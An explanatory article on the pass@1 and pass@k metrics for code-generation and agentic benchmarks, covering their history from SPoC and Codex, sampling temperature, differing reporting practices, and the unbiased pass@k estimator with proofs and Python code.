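# The pass@1 metric: its origin in code generation benchmarks and its use for long agentic tasks

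## What is a pass@1 score?

Pass@1 (read "pass at one") is the probability that an AI system completes a task in a single attempt, averaged over a fixed set of test tasks. The measure comes from tests in which language models wrote a short program for each exercise. AI companies and independent testers now usually report it as the main score for agents, which are language models that carry out a task through many actions, such as running commands and editing files. For example, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* reports all scores for Google's own models as pass@1 unless otherwise noted.

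Pass@1 is defined as a probability because a language model given the same task twice may produce one right answer and one wrong one.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software uses those probabilities to pick one. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks a less likely one. The new token is added to the text, and the model computes its next probabilities from the longer text, so a different token near the start can lead to a different program by the end.

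The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software usually raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 69% and 31%, at 0.2 about 88% and 12%, and at 2 about 55% and 45%. As T approaches zero, the more likely token's probability approaches 100%, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

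A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, which in theory removes all chance. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

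The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. When the researchers switched to routines whose results did not depend on the server's load, all 1,000 texts were identical.

When two tokens are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences can change which one greedy decoding picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two answers to the same question. The model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other, so greedy decoding picked a different word each time.

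### Benchmarks, checkers and agents

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with a checker that decides whether an attempt passed. For programming tasks, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the submitted code on known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Other checkers compare the final contents of a database with the contents the task called for, or use a second language model to grade an answer against a list of criteria. Pass@1 requires a pass or fail result from the checker, whichever method it uses.

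In the older code generation benchmarks, an attempt is a single response to a prompt. The model writes its response without feedback on whether the code runs, and a checker then passes or fails it.

An agent's attempt has more in it. The model works in a loop: it asks for an action, such as opening a file or running the tests, reads the result, and then decides what to do next. The software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits is the scaffold (some authors write "harness"). Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, set this out formally. An attempt consists of K steps. At step k the model receives everything written so far and generates a response G_k, and the environment returns a result R_k, such as the output of a command. Put end to end, with the opening instructions C_1 in front, these make up the trajectory:

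C_1, G_1, R_1, G_2, R_2, …, G_K, R_K

All of this is still one attempt, whether K is 3 or 500. The checker normally looks at the final state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the attempt succeeds only if the database holds a reservation.

An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and to some extent on the machine they run on. Anthropic ran the same benchmark of command-line tasks with different amounts of computing resources and found a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. An agent that runs out of memory while installing software may fail a task it would otherwise have passed. This problem does not affect a model that only writes a function for someone else to test.

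### The probability and its estimate

Take a benchmark with N tasks and number them from 1 to N. For task i, let p_i be the probability that a given system passes it in one attempt under fixed conditions: the same model, scaffold, temperature, time limit and so on. Pass@1 is the average of these probabilities:

pass@1 = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

The p_i can differ enormously within one benchmark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three of them for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on exercises from their benchmark HumanEval. Codex had a 0.9 chance of correctly writing a function that adds one to every number in a list, a 0.17 chance for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.005 chance for one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters. If these three exercises were the whole benchmark, pass@1 would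 be 35.8%.

Researchers can't observe any p_i directly. Each attempt at a task only passes or fails, so they compute the fraction of attempts that passed. With one attempt at each of the three exercises, that fraction can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. About three times in four, Codex would pass the first exercise, fail the other two and score 33%. Sometimes the same model would score 0% or 67%. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the fraction changes in much smaller steps and is usually closer to the true average, but it is still an estimate. Over many benchmark runs, each consisting of one attempt at every task, the average of these fractions approaches pass@1.

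Writers use pass@1 interchangeably for the probability of solving a task on the first try and the fraction of tasks solved. An Anthropic article explains a pass@1 of 50% as meaning that a model succeeds at half the tasks on its first try, which is a fair description of a typical benchmark run. The same article points out that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. In that case, the set of tasks the model passes will vary from run to run.

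### Three practices under one name

Researchers arrive at a published pass@1 in at least three ways, and the label does not reveal which.

Bjarnason and colleagues report that most researchers run an agent once on each task and publish the fraction solved as its pass@1 score, and that this has become standard in papers, model releases and public leaderboards.

Others also make one attempt per task but set the temperature to 0. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, did this with four OpenAI models and described the result as a single deterministic sample per problem. Their fifth model, o3-mini, is a reasoning model, which generates a long stretch of working before its answer, and it only accepts a temperature of 1. They note that the study's pass@1 figures therefore come from two different practices.

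Some testers sample several attempts at every task and take the mean. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), calculating pass@1 as the average of the results, with 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. It sampled between 4 and 64 responses per question at temperature 0.6, using more for small test sets, with 64 for a mathematics competition and 16 or 8 for larger sets. The laboratory had found that greedy decoding made long outputs more repetitive and made scores vary widely between successive versions of the model.

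All three appear in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes how the company tests and ranks models. The default temperature is 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others. Each model gets one attempt per question on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 exam questions. It gets three attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, and five per problem on a set of physics problems. The company publishes all these results as pass@1.

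One sampled attempt and the mean of several estimate the same probability of passing, provided the temperature and other conditions match, but the mean is less noisy. Averaging gives the system no extra chances, because a task passed once in five attempts adds only one fifth of a pass to the total. Counting that task as fully solved would instead measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Google also averages over several trials on smaller benchmarks, and it rules out majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most frequent answer.

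Setting the temperature to 0 can change the p_i themselves. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real software projects, with ten runs at each setting. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2, another model in the same scaffold, averaged 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise. So a temperature-0 score may or may not be close to the score at the setting people use, and one has to run both to find out.

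Rounding errors keep temperature 0 from removing all chance. If it removed all chance, every p_i would be exactly 0 or 1, and a single benchmark run would give the exact pass@1 at that setting. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics chips and batch sizes, and one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation vanished on that test when they switched to more precise arithmetic. An agent's results might still vary with more precise arithmetic, since its tools and the timing of their responses can also differ between attempts.

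### Two agents with the same score

Even a perfectly measured pass@1 score is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show how often an agent solves each one. For example, if one agent solves each of ten tasks with probability 0.6, and another always solves the same six and never solves the other four, both have a pass@1 score of 0.6.

| | p_i on tasks 1–6 | p_i on tasks 7–10 | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
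| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Agent B | 1 | 0 | 60% |

Agent A has a success rate of 0.6 on each of the ten tasks, while agent B has a rate of 1 on six tasks and 0 on the other four. Both average to a pass@1 of 60%, so the score alone can't distinguish the two agents.

### From short programs to hours of work

Researchers first used the score on small exercises. The correct answer to the list exercise above is a single line of code. In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) had five postgraduate programmers rate the difficulty of the 164 HumanEval problems, and they judged 84.8% of them easy by majority vote.

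Pass@1 is now also used to score agents on much longer tasks. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench allows an agent up to eight hours on each task, although the leading models rarely or never run out of time. Artificial Analysis allows an agent up to 500 steps on each of these tasks, counts an attempt as a pass only if every test passes, and uses the resulting pass@1 score in its ranking of models. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) contains 20 software tasks, on which an attempt uses 27.2 million tokens on average. The agents tested solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

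Some builders of benchmarks for long agentic tasks doubt that pass@1 is an adequate measure. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, warns that pass@1 from a single run can misrepresent an agent, since an erratic one may look strong or weak depending on which run is reported. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) criticizes pass/fail scoring itself because it gives little idea of how far an agent got before it went wrong.

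A practical argument in favor of pass@1 is that people who hand a job to an agent usually want it done the first time. Anthropic gives this as the reason pass@1 is often the figure of most interest in coding. The argument applies to an eight-hour job as much as to one line of Python, and perhaps more, because a second attempt would take so much longer. People still dispute whether an average of pass-or-fail results from first attempts is a sound basis for ranking agents when each result represents hours of work.

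## Where did pass@k and pass@1 come from?

Pass@1 is the simplest case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task passes. Both names seem to date from 2021, when OpenAI researchers used them in the paper that introduced Codex. The researchers credited the measure to a 2019 Stanford project, which had counted something slightly different under another name.

### Comparing the text of programs

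Before then, researchers mostly judged a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. A common score was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts how many short sequences of words the output shares with the reference. BLEU takes little computation and doesn't require running the program.

Comparing programs as text is unreliable because two programs can do the same thing in different words. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from C++, where "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" have the same effect but don't match as text. Most datasets at the time had no tests to run, so they offered no alternative to comparing text.

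### SPoC and its budget of trials

Kulal and colleagues wanted to turn pseudocode into working C++. Their pseudocode described each line of a program in plain language, such as "read n". They collected 18,356 programs, averaging 14.7 lines each, from the programming contest website Codeforces and paid 59 crowdworkers to write the descriptions. Each program came with public tests, which the system could use while it worked, and hidden tests for the final check.

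Their system used a translation model to suggest up to 100 versions of each line, each with a probability. It then combined the most probable versions into a whole program, compiled it and ran it on the public tests. If the program failed, the system tried another combination. Each round of compiling and running counted as one trial. The system submitted a program once it passed the public tests, and the program then had to pass the hidden tests too.

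The main measure was the "success rate at B", the fraction of examples for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. Using the most probable version of every line solved about 25% of the examples, while the best search method solved 44.7% with 100 trials. The model's first choice for a single line was right 84 to 87% of the time, but a program usually needs all its lines to be right.

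The SPoC paper doesn't use the name pass@k, and neither do two papers that built on it the next year. *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (2020) gives success rates at budgets of 10 and 100, and *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) gives the fraction of problems solved within B attempts. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI later wrote that Kulal's team had used "the pass@k metric", so the name probably originated there. A later review, *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), credits pass@k to the Codex paper alone.

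SPoC's trials built on each other, unlike the independent attempts in pass@k. Compilation errors caused 88.7% of the failures in the basic search, and the improved methods used the compiler's error message to work out which line to replace. SPoC also allowed only one program to be run against the hidden tests. Today, the whole search would count as a single attempt, and the success rate at 100 trials would be close to the pass@1 of a system that can compile and test its own code.

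### Codex and HumanEval

Chen and colleagues made Codex by training GPT models further on 159 GB of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The largest version had 12 billion parameters. It wrote the body of a function from its first line and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do.

To test Codex, OpenAI researchers wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. For example, it had more than ten public collections of solutions to Codeforces problems.

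Like Kulal et al., *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* objected to BLEU mainly because a task has a vast number of correct programs, and a comparison with one reference can't recognize them all. The paper added that programmers judge code by running tests, and that most organizations require new code to pass tests before accepting it.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also plotted the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect programs for four randomly chosen HumanEval problems. The two groups overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. A model could therefore improve its BLEU score without writing more working programs.

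Four problems is a small sample, but other papers found the same. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) studied a different model and found little correlation between BLEU and passing the tests. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) found a similar overlap in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Text comparison is still in use, though. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses pass@k as its main measure but also reports CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code.

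With one sample per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval. GPT-3, an earlier general language model, solved none. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7%. When the researchers generated 100 programs per problem with Codex-S, the share of problems solved depended on how they chose among the programs.

| Programs from Codex-S | How one is chosen | Problems solved |
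|---|---|---|
| 1 | No choice | 37.7% |
| 100 | Highest mean log-probability | 44.5% |
| 100 | Any program that passes the tests | 77.5% |

A program's mean log-probability is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. It requires no tests, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. Choosing the program with the highest sum of the logarithms, instead of the highest average, sometimes worked slightly worse than choosing at random. The sum falls with every extra token, so it favors short programs.

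### A perfect selector

The 77.5% in the last row is a pass@100 score. Chen and colleagues point out that one can read pass@k as the score when an oracle that already knows the unit tests picks the best of k samples.

People who use a code-writing model often have no such oracle. The researchers give the example of an autocomplete tool, which should offer one suggestion rather than a hundred to a user who has typed a description but has no tests yet. For that user, the relevant results are 37.7% and 44.5%. The 33-point gap between 44.5% and 77.5% comes from problems for which Codex-S had written a correct program but the ranking put an incorrect one first. So pass@100 measures how often a model can produce a correct program in 100 attempts, but a user still needs a way to find that program.

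The researchers also considered the case where a user has a few tests. They used APPS, a set of coding-website problems whose descriptions include three example inputs and outputs. They generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept only those that got all three examples right. On the introductory problems, a single program chosen from the remainder passed the full tests 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a program chosen without filtering. They called the higher figure "filtered pass@1", though the model had generated 1,000 programs per problem to produce the one that was run on the full tests.

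The researchers also explain that they took many samples to approximate how programmers work. Programmers try one approach, find bugs, fix them and try again, whereas the researchers generated many programs and selected one that passed.

Generating 100 separate samples only loosely approximates how people program. A programmer who reads an error message changes the next version accordingly, but Codex wrote all 100 programs from the same prompt, with no information about which had failed. SPoC's search was closer to real programming in this respect. Today's agents run tests, read the errors and edit their code within one attempt, so their pass@1 scores include the repeated fixes that the Codex researchers imitated with separate samples. This makes it hard to compare an agent's pass@1 with one from 2021.

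### Why the best temperature depends on k

Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1, and 0.8 gave the highest pass@100.

At a low temperature, the model mostly writes the programs it gives the highest probability, which helps when it has only one attempt. But a hundred such programs may be nearly identical and all fail for the same reason. A higher temperature makes a typical program worse but the set more varied, and that variety helps pass@100 because only one of the hundred programs has to be correct.

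Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. At a low temperature, a model solves task A 90% of the time and never solves task B. At a higher temperature, it solves A 50% of the time and B 5% of the time.

| | Task A | Task B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| High temperature | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 99.7% |

At the higher temperature, the chance of solving task B at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The low temperature gives a higher pass@1 but a much lower pass@100.

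A model's pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from different sampling temperatures. When the Codex researchers plotted the two measures against model size, they used a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For Codex-S, they used 0 and 1. Others use one temperature throughout. Liu and colleagues sampled at 0.8 for pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10, which probably lowered their pass@1 scores.

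### How one attempt became the headline

In 2021, it wasn't obvious that the single-attempt score would become the standard. A month after the Codex paper, Austin and colleagues at Google published Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python tasks that crowdworkers wrote, each with three tests. Their headline result was that their largest model could solve 59.6% of the problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passed.

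Only about 15 to 17% of the individual samples passed. This is an estimate of pass@1, although the researchers didn't use that name and called it a measure of the model's overall reliability. They considered the share of problems that at least one sample solved a natural measure of correctness because a user could automatically discard programs that failed the tests. This made sense for MBPP, where the prompt contained all three tests. This share also counted some very unlikely successes, since for many of the solved problems only one or two of the 80 samples had passed.

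A change to the set-up could even improve one measure and worsen the other. When the prompt went from one example problem to two, the share of problems the model solved rose from 55.2% to 59.0%, but the share of its samples that passed fell from 15.30% to 15.14%. That fall is small enough to be noise, but someone who looked only at single attempts would have seen no benefit from the extra example.

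Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) used a measure between these extremes in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests. They noted that contests penalize wrong submissions, so unlimited tries would be unrealistic. Under their measure, n@k, the system generates k programs, chooses n of them to submit, and solves the problem if any of the n passes the hidden tests.

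Li and colleagues usually set n, the number of submissions allowed, to 10. AlphaCode generated a large number of programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem description, and grouped the rest to choose a small set of candidates. It solved 34.2% of the test problems with at most 10 submissions each. In this notation, pass@k is k@k because the system submits every program to the hidden tests, and Li and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on what a system can achieve with k samples. The notation also distinguishes 1@1, where the system generates one program and submits it, from 1@1000, where it generates 1,000 and submits one. The label pass@1 can refer to either, as the filtered scores for Codex show.

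Reports on new models soon gave a single figure. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists HumanEval scores of 67.0% for GPT-4, 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 26.2% for Google's PaLM, in a table with tests of general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. A single-attempt score suits such a table because allowing a hundred guesses at a multiple-choice question would be meaningless. Pass@1 also takes less computation, since it can be estimated from one program per problem, while pass@100 needs at least a hundred.

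HumanEval spread through these reports. According to *LNE-Blocking* (2025), the first publications on Llama 2, Code Llama, CodeGen and Llama 3.1 all used it, and Yadav and colleagues list StarCoder, Gemma and Claude 3 among the models whose developers used both HumanEval and MBPP. Reports on specialized code models often still included scores for larger k alongside pass@1. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends pass@1 for tools that make one suggestion, such as code completion, and larger k for testing what a model can do with several attempts. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses pass@1 as its primary measure because developers tend to look at only one solution.

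By 2023, pass@1 could mean a score from either greedy decoding or sampling. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports the two separately, and on HumanEval, WizardCoder-CodeLlama scored 73.2% with greedy decoding and 61.6% with sampling. The paper also reports a greedy score of 88.4% for GPT-4, whereas OpenAI had reported 67.0% two months earlier. Changes to the model or a different prompt might explain the gap.

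Newer code benchmarks still use pass@1 as their main score and often average it over several samples. *DevBench* (2026) takes five samples per task across six programming languages, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 43.5%. *Multi-LCB* (2026) averages ten runs in each of 12 languages, and one version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.8% in Python and 50.5% in Go.

### HumanEval in 2025 and 2026

A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines this as the point when a critical mass of models has scored above about 90%. Yadav and colleagues warned in 2024 that code benchmarks were approaching this point. GPT-4 had a pass@1 of only 12.4% on their own harder set of Python problems.

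In 2025, HumanEval was still the de facto standard for testing how well models write code from descriptions, according to the review mentioned above. It is now of little use for the strongest models. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, measured the pass@1 of four models on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but about 80 times as many tests, and on problems from Codeforces contests held after July 1, 2026.

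| Model | HumanEval+ | Contests after July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2% | 23.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 21.9% |

The first two models are 0.3 percentage points apart on HumanEval+, which is less than one problem, but 42 points apart on the recent contests. Two models with nearly the same HumanEval+ score can therefore differ greatly in ability. Kadam considers HumanEval+ probably contaminated, meaning that its problems or their solutions were in the models' training data. None of the models could have trained on the contest problems, which appeared after the models' training data ended. But the contest problems are also much harder, so the lower scores don't show how much of the HumanEval+ result comes from memorization.

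Scores on the old problems still distinguish smaller models. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) calls HumanEval and MBPP saturated but reports scores on both for base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. One of these, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, scores 54.9% on HumanEval. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares small open models by pass@1 and pass@8 on HumanEval, and EngGPT2-16B-A3B has a pass@1 of 45.2%. HumanEval+ is also still convenient for experiments on prompts, such as the one by Jadhav and colleagues.

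Long agentic tasks can reveal differences between models that HumanEval+ misses. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks in real software projects, Kadam reports a pass@1 of 75.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15.5% for Gemma 4 31B.

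## How does the unbiased pass@k estimator work?

The simplest way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at every task and count the tasks with at least one pass. The result is right on average but noisy, because each task is recorded only as a pass or a fail. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per task for values of k up to 100, and used all of them to estimate how often a group of k attempts would contain at least one pass. At k = 1, their formula reduces to the fraction of attempts that passed.

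### Counting groups of attempts

Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass. Mathematicians write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, so there are C(n, k) possible groups of k attempts. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only failures. The estimate is the share of groups with at least one pass:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

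Researchers calculate this for each task and then average over the tasks.

For example, if 3 of 10 attempts pass and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k must include a pass, and the estimate is 1.

### Why the estimator is unbiased

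An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the quantity it estimates. Here, one repetition is n new attempts at the same task. If each attempt passes with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the true pass@k for the task is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that the estimator is unbiased. A group of k attempts chosen before seeing any results, such as the first k, scores 1 if it contains a pass and 0 if it doesn't. Over many repetitions, this score averages 1 − (1 − p)^k, the true pass@k. The same is true of every other group of k attempts, so it is also true of the mean score over all groups, which is the estimator. The scores are correlated because the groups overlap, but this doesn't change the expected value of their mean.

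Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. The probability of exactly i passes in n attempts is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). The average share of groups with no pass is therefore

Σ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), for i from 0 to n − k

The sum stops at n − k because with more passes than that, no group of k consists only of failures. Writing out the factorials gives C(n − i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, i), so the sum equals

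(1 − p)^k · Σ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i)

The remaining sum adds up the probabilities of every possible number of passes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1. This leaves (1 − p)^k, the true probability that k attempts all fail.

### A form that computers can handle

With n = 200 and k = 100, C(n, k) is a 59-digit number. Chen and colleagues warn that calculating the formula directly with numbers this large is unreliable, and they give an equivalent product:

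estimated pass@k = 1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × … × (1 − k/n)

The product has one factor for each attempt that passed. If three of ten attempts passed and five of the ten are chosen at random, the chance that the five exclude the first passing attempt is 5/10. If they do, the five come from the other nine attempts, so the chance that they also exclude the second is 4/9. The chance that they then exclude the third is 3/8. Multiplying the three gives 1/12, or 21/252.

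In Python, the calculation takes a few lines:

```
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if n - c < k:
        return 1.0
    all_fail = 1.0
    for j in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        all_fail *= 1 - k / j
    return 1 - all_fail
```

Other benchmarks have copied the method. For example, *HLS-Eval* (Abi-Karam and Hao, 2025) uses it to score models that write code for designing computer chips. The estimator's code is only correct if n is at least k. With five attempts, no passes and k = 10, it would return a perfect score.

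### Why the obvious formula is too low

A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, substitutes c/n for p in the formula for the true value, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With 3 passes in 10 attempts and k = 5, it is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, below the unbiased estimate of 0.917.

If p happened to be exactly 0.3, the plug-in estimate of 0.832 would be correct and 0.917 would be too high. But an agent with p = 0.3 gets exactly 3 passes in only about a quarter of experiments. Here are all the possible results for that agent:

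| Passes in 10 attempts | How often | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate of pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 100% | 99.0% or more |
| Average | | 83.2% | 76.0% |

The true pass@5 is 83.2%. The unbiased estimates average exactly that, while the plug-in estimates average 7 points less.

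The reason is that, for k above 1, the curve 1 − (1 − x)^k is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening out. Underestimating p therefore lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it. With k = 5, if c/n is 0.2 half the time and 0.4 the other half, it averages 0.3, but the plug-in estimates of 67.2% and 92.2% average 79.7%, below the 83.2% that p = 0.3 gives. This is an example of Jensen's inequality.

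The plug-in formula is also equivalent to drawing k attempts from the n with replacement, so it can count the same failure several times. In the example, each draw has a 7/10 probability of being a failure. Without replacement, if every earlier draw was a failure, the probabilities are 7/10, 6/9, 5/8, 4/7 and 3/6, because each failure drawn leaves fewer behind. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) states that reusing an observed attempt is not equivalent to making a new one.

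More attempts reduce the bias, but slowly. With 50 attempts instead of 10, the plug-in estimates for this agent would average 81.8% instead of 76.0%. A reader might conclude that the agent had improved, when only the number of attempts had changed. Chen and colleagues found that a gap remains even when n is more than five times k. They recommend the unbiased estimator mainly because it allows fair comparisons between scores based on different numbers of attempts.

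Bias is a better reason than variance to avoid the plug-in formula. In the example above, the two estimates are about equally noisy, with standard deviations of 22 points for the plug-in and 21 for the unbiased estimator. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, nevertheless rejects the plug-in partly for its "excessive variance".

### Why n should be well above k

The estimator requires n to be at least k, since k attempts can't be chosen from fewer than k. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator exists when n is less than k. The simplest case is estimating pass@2 from one attempt. Any formula would assign one number to a pass and another to a failure, so its average plotted against p would be a straight line. But pass@2 is 2p − p², a curve that no straight line matches for every p.

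The estimator works at n = k, but it is then as noisy as simply making k attempts and checking whether any pass. For a task with p = 0.3, the standard deviation of the pass@5 estimate is 37 percentage points with 5 attempts, 21 with 10 and 13 with 20. Averaging over many tasks makes the benchmark's score much less noisy than the estimate for a single task.

Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With q = 1 − p, the variance for one task is

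Σ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · (q^(2k−r) − q^(2k)), for r from 1 to k

The expression in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k share exactly r attempts. Groups that share many attempts tend to give the same result, so averaging over them removes little noise. With n = 6 and k = 5, for example, there are six groups, but any two share four of their five attempts. When n = k there is only one group, and the variance is that of a single yes-or-no result.

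Researchers often set the number of attempts to at least twice k. *QuestA* follows this rule, and Liu and colleagues used 20 attempts for values of k up to 10. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the largest possible error over all values of p and concludes that two to four times k is enough. Following the rule gets expensive on long agentic tasks, since measuring pass@5 would take at least ten attempts at each task.

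*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates pass@k for k above n with the extra assumption that the success probabilities of a benchmark's tasks follow a beta distribution or a mixture of several. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The method fits the distribution to the observed passes and uses it to calculate pass@k for any k.

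They tested their method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per question. Using only 10 of those attempts, they estimated the average of pass@1 through pass@60 with a mean error of 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for the plug-in formula. But when n was at least k, the unbiased estimator was more accurate than their method on all three collections of questions, and they recommend using the unbiased estimator in that case.

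### Pass@1 needs no special formula

At k = 1, each group is a single attempt, and the estimator becomes

1 − (n − c)/n = c/n

When k = 1, the plug-in formula also gives c/n. Its curve is then a straight line, so overestimates and underestimates of p cancel out. An unbiased pass@1 is therefore the fraction of attempts that passed, averaged over tasks.

If an agent solves a task with probability p = 0.3, its expected score is 30% whether it gets one attempt or ten, because pass@1 is unbiased for any number of attempts. More attempts make the score less noisy, and with ten its standard deviation falls from 46 percentage points to 14.

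### Pass@5 for agents A and B

Agent A from the first section solves each of ten tasks with probability 0.6, so it fails all five of five attempts at a given task with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Agent B, which always solves six of the tasks and never the other four, gains nothing from extra attempts.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 99.0% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% |

Putting the overall pass@1 of 60% into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ would give 99.0% for both agents, which is 39 points too high for agent B. More attempts don't correct this error. Using the plug-in formula on each task is a different mistake, which makes the result too low. Because pass@5 can't be worked out from a published pass@1 alone, Milletarì and Kundu advise calculating pass@k for each task before averaging.

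### What the estimator assumes

The proofs assume that all attempts at a task are independent and have the same probability p of passing. The model, scaffold, environment and checker therefore have to stay fixed. If a company updates its model halfway through the attempts, p may change, and the results no longer describe a single system.

Attempts are not independent if the agent keeps notes from one to the next, or if one server fault affects several of them. Suppose a task requires a tool that works on half of all days, and the agent passes whenever the tool works. Attempts on separate days each pass with probability 0.5, so the true pass@5 is 96.9%. If the testers make all their attempts on one day, the attempts either all pass or all fail, so the pass@5 estimate is either 100% or 0% and averages 50%.

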